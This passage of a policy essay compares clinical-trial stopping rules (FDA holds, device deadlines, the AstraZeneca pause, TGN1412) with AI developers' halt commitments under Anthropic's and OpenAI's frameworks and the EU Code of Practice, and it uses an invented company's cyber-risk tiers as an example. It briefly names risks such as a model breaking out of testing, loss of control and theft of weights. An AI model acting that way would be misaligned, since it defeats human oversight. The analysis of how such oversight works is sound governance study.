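The FDA can also stop a trial for a life-threatening disease if men or women who could have children are excluded because of possible reproductive harm. It can stop a later-phase trial if the plan clearly cannot meet its stated aims.

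Much of the protection for patients comes from the FDA's power to stop a trial when the sponsor hasn't supplied enough evidence to judge whether the drug is dangerous. The FDA doesn't have to show that it is, so the burden of proof falls on the party that wants to proceed, as it did under Tarn's rule.

The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, can impose a hold by telephone with a brief explanation, but must send a written explanation within 30 days. The director normally tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor first, but can skip that step if patients face immediate and serious risk. Once a hold begins, no new patients may start the drug. Those already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety, since stopping some drugs abruptly could do more harm than continuing them.

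To restart a trial, the sponsor must fix the listed problems or otherwise satisfy the FDA. Once the sponsor sends a complete response, the agency has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain why not. If the agency misses that deadline, the sponsor still has to wait, although a new trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration and suggest that the FDA bring in outside experts, but the trial stays stopped in the meantime.

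In worse cases the FDA can terminate the application. The sponsor must then end every trial under it and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. The sponsor usually gets a chance to respond before termination, but if continuing would put people in immediate and substantial danger, the order takes effect at once and any hearing comes afterwards, according to eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*.

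The FDA's hold has nearly everything Tarn's rule had, including a named decision-maker and a condition for restarting. Its trigger is vaguer, since no number defines an "unreasonable" risk. This vagueness is workable because a reviewer who knows the drug makes the decision, and because the FDA can act on incomplete evidence.

### Deadlines for device trials

A sponsor also has its own duty to stop a trial. Under the eCFR rule on sponsors' duties, if a drug trial poses an unreasonable and significant risk, the sponsor must end it within five working days of deciding that it should end. This leaves a gap, because the sponsor can delay that decision.

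Section 812.46 of the device regulations partly closes this gap. The sponsor must immediately evaluate any unanticipated harm from the device. If it determines that the harm poses an unreasonable risk, it must end the affected parts of the trial as soon as possible. Under the version published by govinfo (1998), it must do so within five working days of that determination and within 15 working days of first hearing of the harm, so a sponsor that takes 12 working days to decide has only three left to stop.

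eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports* gives an investigator up to 10 working days to report the harm to the sponsor, so a dangerous trial could still run for 25 working days without anyone missing a deadline. The sponsor also has to stop the trial only if it concludes that the risk is unreasonable. If it wrongly concludes otherwise, the deadline doesn't apply, and the ethics board or the FDA has to intervene.

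The sponsor cannot restart a device trial on its own. If the regulations class the device as a significant risk, both the ethics board and the FDA must approve. For other devices, the ethics board must approve, and the FDA must too if the sponsor stopped because of an unreasonable risk. This division of labour is sensible because the sponsor gets the reports first and can stop quickest, but also has the most to gain from an early restart.

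### What EU member states can do

In the European Union, a member state that has grounds for thinking a device trial breaks the Medical Device Regulation can revoke the trial's authorisation, suspend or terminate the trial, or make the sponsor change it under Article 76 (EUR-Lex, 2017). Unless it needs to act immediately, the member state must first ask the sponsor, the investigator or both for an opinion, which is due within seven days. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) gives member states much the same powers over drug trials.

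These orders apply only on the state's own territory, so other member states can let the trial continue. A state that issues one must tell the European Commission and every other member state why. A sponsor that halts a device trial for safety reasons must tell every member state involved within 24 hours. If it halts the trial temporarily or ends it early for any other reason, it has 15 days to notify the state concerned and justify the decision. It must also submit a report within three months, and the report then becomes public. These rules would have required Pharmacia to explain why it stopped its trial, but not to continue it.

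### How device makers judge remaining risk

Regulators ask whether a risk is reasonable. To answer before they put a device in a patient, most manufacturers use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. It defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, then estimates each risk, reduces it and evaluates what is left. If the remaining risk is still too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's medical benefit.

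A hypothetical insulin pump has a valve that can stick open and deliver too much insulin. Its maker's limit is one hospital stay from this fault per 100,000 patients a year.

1. Estimate: the valve sticks in 1 in 500 patients a year, and 1 in 10 of those patients needs hospital care. That is 1/500 × 1/10, or 20 hospital stays per 100,000 patients.
2. Reduce: a better valve halves the figure to 10. An automatic cut-off prevents 80 percent of those, leaving 2.
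3. Evaluate: 2 is still above the limit of 1, and the engineers can find no other practicable improvement.
4. Weigh: compared with injections, the pump prevents 50 hospital stays per 100,000 patients a year. The maker can justify accepting the remaining 2.

If the pump prevented only one hospital stay, the risk would remain unacceptable, and the maker would have to redesign the pump, restrict its use or abandon it. The maker must also check whether the cut-off creates a new danger, such as leaving someone without insulin, and judge all the device's remaining risks together.

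The standard sets no limit, so a careless maker could have chosen 5 per 100,000 and skipped the last step. EU device law is stricter. The version published by EUR-Lex requires makers to reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, even after meeting their own limit. They must try safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training.

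The EU also applies the idea of acceptable remaining risk to AI, but weighing risk against benefit is harder there. A diabetic who accepts the pump's risk also gets its benefit, while someone killed in an attack planned with an AI model's help may never have used the model. An AI developer also has no equivalent of years of valve failures from which to estimate the probability of harm. Under ISO 14971, a device maker that cannot estimate a probability lists the possible consequences and judges the risk from those. For a biological weapon, that method would make almost any benefit look small.

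### The AstraZeneca pause

On 6 September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its trials of the covid vaccine it had developed with the University of Oxford, after a woman in the British trial showed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The trials had also paused briefly in July, when another British volunteer had neurological symptoms that doctors later attributed to multiple sclerosis. One case among thousands of volunteers could easily have been a coincidence, and was far from enough to cross a statistical limit. But transverse myelitis is rare and serious, and doctors had long worried that vaccines might occasionally cause it.

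The Serum Institute of India, which was running its own trial of the vaccine, did not join the pause at first. India's regulator demanded an explanation on 9 September and ordered the institute to suspend recruitment on 11 September.

Independent experts reviewed the case, and the British regulator agreed on 12 September that the trial could resume. Other countries made their own decisions.

| Country | Restart or permission to restart | Days after 6 September |
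| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 12 September | 6 |
| Brazil | 14 September | 8 |
| India | 15 September | 9 |
| Japan | 2 October | 26 |
| United States | 23 October | 47 |

The FDA kept its hold for almost seven weeks while it reviewed safety data from the vaccine's trials around the world. It reached the same conclusion as the British regulator about the same illness. Neither had proof that the vaccine was harmless. Oxford told volunteers that either the illnesses were unlikely to be linked to the vaccine or there was too little evidence to say. In effect, the trials could restart if the remaining risk looked acceptable during a pandemic, with closer monitoring.

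That judgement seems reasonable, but the trials could not have caught every side effect. In early 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine, doctors found that it could cause dangerous blood clots in roughly one or two people per 100,000. A trial with tens of thousands of volunteers could easily have had no cases.

### TGN1412 and harm that outran the rule

Every power described so far depends on someone noticing a problem before many people are exposed. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, doctors gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Two others received a placebo. It was the drug's first use in humans, and the dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated.

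The trial plan called for four groups of volunteers at rising doses, with a review before each increase. Within a group, however, infusions began only about 10 minutes apart, so starting all eight people took little more than an hour. Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the men, reported that all six who received the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. By that night they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. The British regulator suspended the trial the next day, too late to protect them. All six survived, some with lasting injuries.

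A stricter stopping limit or a more independent committee would have made no difference, because the trial's chance to stop came between groups and the men were harmed within the first one. Waiting two hours between dosing the first man and the second would probably have spared the other five. An expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended this kind of spacing for high-risk drugs. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have any biological effect in humans, and not only on what animals had tolerated. The monkeys had been a poor guide because their immune cells responded differently to the antibody.

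For an AI developer, the equivalent of the 10-minute gap is the time between giving a model a new ability or wider access and finding out how the model uses it. Spacing out these changes can work even when nobody knows what to look for, if the harm appears before the next change. It would not have helped with Vioxx, where the damage took months to become clear.

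## What AI companies have promised, and who in the company decides

AI companies have mostly written their own rules for halting development, and their own executives decide when those rules apply. A drug regulator, by contrast, can stop a trial that its sponsor wants to continue. The AI companies' broadest promise dates from 21 May 2024, when sixteen of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below that point. If no safeguards could keep the risk that low, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

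The Seoul promise has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. The companies also agreed to publish their thresholds and procedures before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Shortly before that summit, OpenAI (2025) reported that it still intended to keep its Seoul commitments, and cited its Preparedness Framework as its way of managing such risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve companies now have a policy of this kind, and lists an if-then commitment to halt development among the common elements.

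### Five companies' rules

Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives a date for each. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) published the third version of its framework in September 2025 and added some new capability levels the following April. The framework's main triggers are critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. To release such a model, Google needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is low enough.

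| Company and date | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Restart condition | Who may change the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that could automate AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have contained the risk | Development and release, as needed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong safety argument or the loss of the lead; in the other case, safeguards as good as rivals' | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
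| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Release at High; further development too at Critical | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level | General release; for AI research abilities, large-scale internal use too | A corporate governance body | That body accepts a safety case | Google |
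| Meta, February 2025 | A model that gives significant help towards a catastrophe, or would uniquely enable one | Release; in the worse case, development too | A leadership team | Safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate" | Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | A model that answers 1 in 20 or more forbidden questions, or a running system that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Release, or the running system | xAI | The rate falls below 1 in 20, or xAI has a more targeted response | xAI |

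Tarn, the invented company, let five outside scientists decide whether to halt. None of these five companies gives outsiders that power, and none names a penalty for ignoring its own rule.

The word "uniquely" weakens Meta's rule, even though the rule covers development. If a rival's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. xAI is the only one of the five with a simple number as its limit for release. The number measures how often the model refuses, so a model of any ability could pass. The limit is also loose. If a forbidden question had a 5 percent chance of getting an answer each time, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked twenty times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

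In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. On policies for halting development, the best company scored 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. Almost none had specified a capability level at which it would pause. The scores predate February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. They also measure companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies would do.

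### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it became able to build more powerful models before it could put the matching safeguards in place. The following month Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended this approach in an essay called *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. Even the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an emergency, such as a reckless rival racing ahead.

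Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment and described more precisely how a pause would work. If a model crossed a capability threshold and Anthropic could not adequately secure it, even with temporary measures, the company would delete the model's weights. It would also monitor any model in pretraining and pause the run if that model became as capable as the one it could not yet secure.

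The same version made it harder to tell whether the trigger had been reached. Anthropic had previously used tests fixed in advance, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing power (adjusted for better algorithms). It replaced both with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance, and that nobody knew enough to set the margin. Both are fair points, but outsiders can check a fixed test more easily than an argument.

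Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for the third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round the misuse filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. But it made the change days before it activated that level and had to meet the standard.

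Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has listed two sets of measures for each dangerous capability: what the company plans to do itself, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate AI research, the industry list includes a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal work and regular public reports on risk. The company wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally.

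Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Pre-set capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. The US government had also moved slowly on AI safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

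### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the policy still includes some duties to delay. It describes three scenarios that depend on competitors, and in two of them Anthropic may have to halt. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

In one scenario, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were eight months ahead but needed a year to make the model safe, it could go ahead once its rivals had nearly caught up, with about four months of safety work left to do.

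In another scenario, competitors have strong safety measures. This scenario applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it does. It does not have this duty if even one of these competitors is careless.

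The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", applies when a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay developing or releasing models in the meantime.

Appendix A therefore requires no halt when competitors are close behind and at least one of them has weak safeguards, which could easily be the usual situation in a competitive industry. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and in April 2026 it added a statement that it might pause outside the listed scenarios. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which does not oblige it to pause.

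Anthropic has also changed its definition of the automation threshold twice since February. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two conditions, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would have seen without much help from AI, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely.

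Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement each year, the doubled rate is 81-fold a year (9 × 9). Under the July revision, Anthropic does not count AI's contribution if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Whether it now has a duty to delay depends mainly on how close its competitors are and how safe their models are. Anthropic makes both judgements itself and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

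### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics said that Anthropic had abandoned its central promise just as it was about to matter. *Time* magazine reported that the company had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the magazine he worried that without fixed triggers, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, whatever other companies did.

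Anthropic mainly answered with the collective-action argument, that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training. The company also said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and that it preferred to acknowledge the problem openly.

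That last argument is a good one, because weakening the commitment in secret would have been worse. The collective-action argument is weaker than it looks as a reason for acting in February, because Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The previous version of the policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor created serious risks without equivalent protections, as long as it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used that exception when it needed to.

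Anthropic used its published amendment procedure to remove the requirement to stop from its policy, and it did not continue past a point where the requirement applied before removing it. In that narrow sense it broke no promise. But employees, customers and legislators who had relied on the 2023 commitment lost most of what it offered, because its value lay in binding the company when stopping became expensive.

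### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contains an explicit instruction to halt. It covers AI's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and speed up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. An example is a model that gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing the model and must protect the model from theft during development.

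The Critical level is for models that create a new kind of threat. Such a model might help an expert develop a pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own. In AI research, a model meets one test for this level if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

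At the Critical level, unlike the level below it, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. For all three kinds of ability, OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere the framework requires those safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so OpenAI could not restart just by writing them down. But OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the framework, and it would itself decide whether a model met that standard.

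AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this vagueness. The review found version 2 clearer than the previous version, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hardly says how certain it must be that its safeguards work. In the terms of Tarn's rule, the framework has a trigger and a scope but not much of a standard of evidence. OpenAI can also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

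In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

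OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how the company contains and monitors models from training to deployment, but it is not a revised Preparedness Framework.

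In August OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter security. This satisfied the instruction to halt only if the new security measures met a Critical standard, which the framework had not defined.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU legal requirements. It uses a much lower bar for serious harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The document has no equivalent of the instruction to halt development at Critical. That instruction is only in the voluntary framework, which OpenAI can rewrite.

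### Who decides inside Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer is an employee who runs and interprets the policy and approves relevant decisions on development and deployment. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next.

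They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can appoint a majority of the board. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

The board and the trust usually receive the decision after it has been made. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the model's marginal risk being low, both must approve the Risk Report. This is probably the strongest internal check in the policy, because it covers the situation in which Appendix A requires no delay. But it depends on the chief executive and the officer acknowledging that marginal risk played a major part.

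The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The two people who would have to order a halt can therefore also propose removing the rule that requires it.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a model. About once a year another outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

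### Who decides inside OpenAI

OpenAI gives a committee more of the work, but the committee doesn't make the final decision. Staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold. It then reviews a second report, on the safeguards, considers how much risk would remain, and recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection.

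The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership can reject the advice or decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Like a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, the group sees the evidence but only advises. However, the leaders it advises also appoint its members, for one-year terms, and choose its chair. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation, but it does not promise to tell the public when leadership has overruled the group.

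The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024, oversees leadership. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member but left that September, when the committee became independent of management. The framework allows the committee to review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Delaware's attorney general strengthened this arrangement in October 2025 as a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. The committee can now require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's thresholds would allow the release.

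On paper this gives OpenAI's committee more power to stop a particular release than Anthropic's trust has in most cases. But the committee depends on the company it oversees for most of its information. It has less control over the rules, because the Frontier Governance Framework does not require its approval for material changes. Those changes go to the committee "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days.

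The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which prepares the evidence for decisions about halting development (covered in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely partly on employees to notice when executives ignore the rules. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of violations, promises to protect the people who make them, and shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 staff. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations.

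On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that their safety concerns, or their willingness to voice them, had anything to do with the firings.

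The three researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although dealing with METR was part of his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that frightens other staff. Without the investigation's findings or the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what is allowed may decide to say nothing.

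OpenAI has continued to work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR as one of four organisations whose assessors will work inside the company. The assessors will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and conversations with employees.

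## The European Union's rule on unacceptable remaining risk

OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their own frameworks, but both have also signed a code of practice containing a halt rule that neither can amend. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the code in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to develop, release or use their most advanced models only if they have found the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code, the EU's AI Act, is compulsory, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

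### How the Code relates to the Act

The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware they run on, according to a summary by Nemko, a testing and certification firm.

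Those duties, in Article 55, took effect in August 2025, and they don't mention a halt. The halt rule is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, as part of one accepted way to carry out the duty to mitigate. A company that doesn't sign the Code can show that it complies by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The Code's legal force is indirect, because the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code. Still, a signatory that ignores the Code loses the easiest way to show that it obeys the law, and a company that never signed may have to prove that its own methods work as well as the Code's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard.

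*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories also included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that did not sign still have the Article 55 duties for any systemic-risk model they offer in the EU.

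### From risk tiers to a decision

The halt rule consists of two short measures in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Measure 4.1 covers how a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 covers what it does next. The risks the Commission counts as systemic include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Fortune (2026).

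For each of these, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. The company then writes acceptance criteria, the tests it uses to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose Tarn, the invented company, is training a model called Heron to sell in Europe. To measure the risk of cyberattacks, Tarn builds 100 imitation company networks and counts how many Heron can break into without human help.

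| Tier | Networks broken into | Safeguards Tarn requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–9 | Ordinary security |
| 2 | 10–39 | A filter that blocks requests for help with attacks |
| 3 | 40–74 | The filter, vetted customers only, and protection of the weights against criminal gangs |
| 4 | 75 or more | None would be enough yet |

1. Tarn's acceptance criterion is that the risk is acceptable if the safeguards for Heron's tier are in place and working. Tarn has to justify this in a written framework, and explain how it will judge all of Heron's systemic risks together.
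2. In May, partway through training, Heron breaks into 28 networks.
3. Tarn adds a safety margin. Outside testers have usually got a third more successes out of its models than its own staff have, so it treats the 28 as 37.
4. A score of 37 puts Heron in tier 2. The filter is working, so Tarn finds the risk acceptable.
5. Tarn looks ahead. The score has been rising by 8 a month, so in June it will probably be 36, or 48 with the margin. That is tier 3, and Tarn can't have the tier 3 safeguards ready before August.

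The Code requires the margin to allow for weak testing, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people might get around or switch off.

In May the risk is still acceptable, but Measure 4.2 already applies because it covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, as well as those that are unacceptable now. In either case, Tarn must make sure the risk is acceptable and will stay so before it proceeds. This is useful because a rule that applied only after the June result would leave Tarn with a tier 3 model and tier 2 safeguards for two months.

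Under Measure 4.2, Tarn must then keep Heron off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. Tarn can proceed only once the new assessment finds the risk acceptable, which might happen if, for example, it finishes the tier 3 safeguards in August and an outside team fails to get past them.

### Does training have to stop?

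It is less clear what should happen to Heron's training between May and August. Measure 4.2 opens with a promise that the company will go ahead with development, release or use only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. Read plainly, this means Tarn must stop training. But none of the three steps is to stop training, so Tarn's lawyers could argue that building the new safeguards while training continues counts as taking appropriate measures.

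The stricter reading is the better one. The words "in particular" introduce the three steps, so the list need not be complete. The Code's opening principles also require signatories to interpret every measure in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Withholding Heron from customers would not reduce the danger that it breaks out of a test or that someone steals it. But a regulator would have to win the argument for the stricter reading before it could enforce a halt. OpenAI's framework is clearer, since it contains an instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level.

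### What the company decides for itself

Tarn chose the line between tiers 2 and 3. If it had set the line at 60 networks, the expected June score of 48 would have been in tier 2, and training could have continued with only a filter. Tarn would have had to justify the number and give an unredacted copy of its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. But the Code sets no limit of its own, much as ISO 14971 lets a device maker choose how much risk to accept.

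The safety margin, which need only be "appropriate", can make as much difference. With a margin of a tenth instead of a third, the expected June score would have been 39.6, just inside tier 2.

Unlike the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 make no exception for a company whose rivals continue development. A company could still create one through its acceptance criteria, for example by defining a risk as acceptable when other available models already pose a similar risk. The AI Office might reject that justification, but the two measures don't rule it out.

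The company also chooses when to check the model during training. It sets these points in advance, for example by date, amount of computing or stage of development, and has to run only lighter checks, such as automated tests. These need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation, though a worrying result should lead to a deeper one. The company must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market and after certain later changes. Tarn's May decision could therefore rest on a quick test. If Tarn used Heron only for its own research, it might never have to do the full assessment, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a model that can automate AI research as one of the most serious risks.

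Regulators can also receive the full test results as late as three weeks after the model's release. The company must send the AI Office a detailed report on the model by the day of release, but may take up to 15 more business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the company must send an interim version without delay, including its reasons for proceeding.

The company itself decides whether to proceed. It must describe in its framework whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on that decision, but it can give them none. Measure 4.1 does not require independent verification of high-stakes judgements, unlike the example framework that METR wrote for an imaginary developer.

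The drafters had reasons for leaving so much open. The independent experts who led the work for nine months mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" in their statement. One constraint is that a code meant to help companies comply with a law can't easily add new duties to it. The Code's opening principles describe finding the best ways to make these models safe as an evolving challenge. Signatories must generally keep up with the state of the art, and may use other methods if they can show equal or better results. A test written into the Code in July 2025 might have been useless a year later. Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning its own fixed tests. The principles also call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, which is a reason not to require a full assessment at every stage of every training run.

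This is a good case for flexibility about tests and timing, but a weaker one for flexibility about the limit itself, because a statement of how much harm is too much doesn't go out of date when a better test appears. The experts expected the text to need revision, and recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

The Code requires a company to estimate in its framework when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now, and to state in each model's report the conditions under which the case for proceeding would fail. The AI Office can later hold the company to both statements.

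### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could ask companies about these duties but not punish them for failing to carry them out. Its powers now range from asking questions to imposing fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
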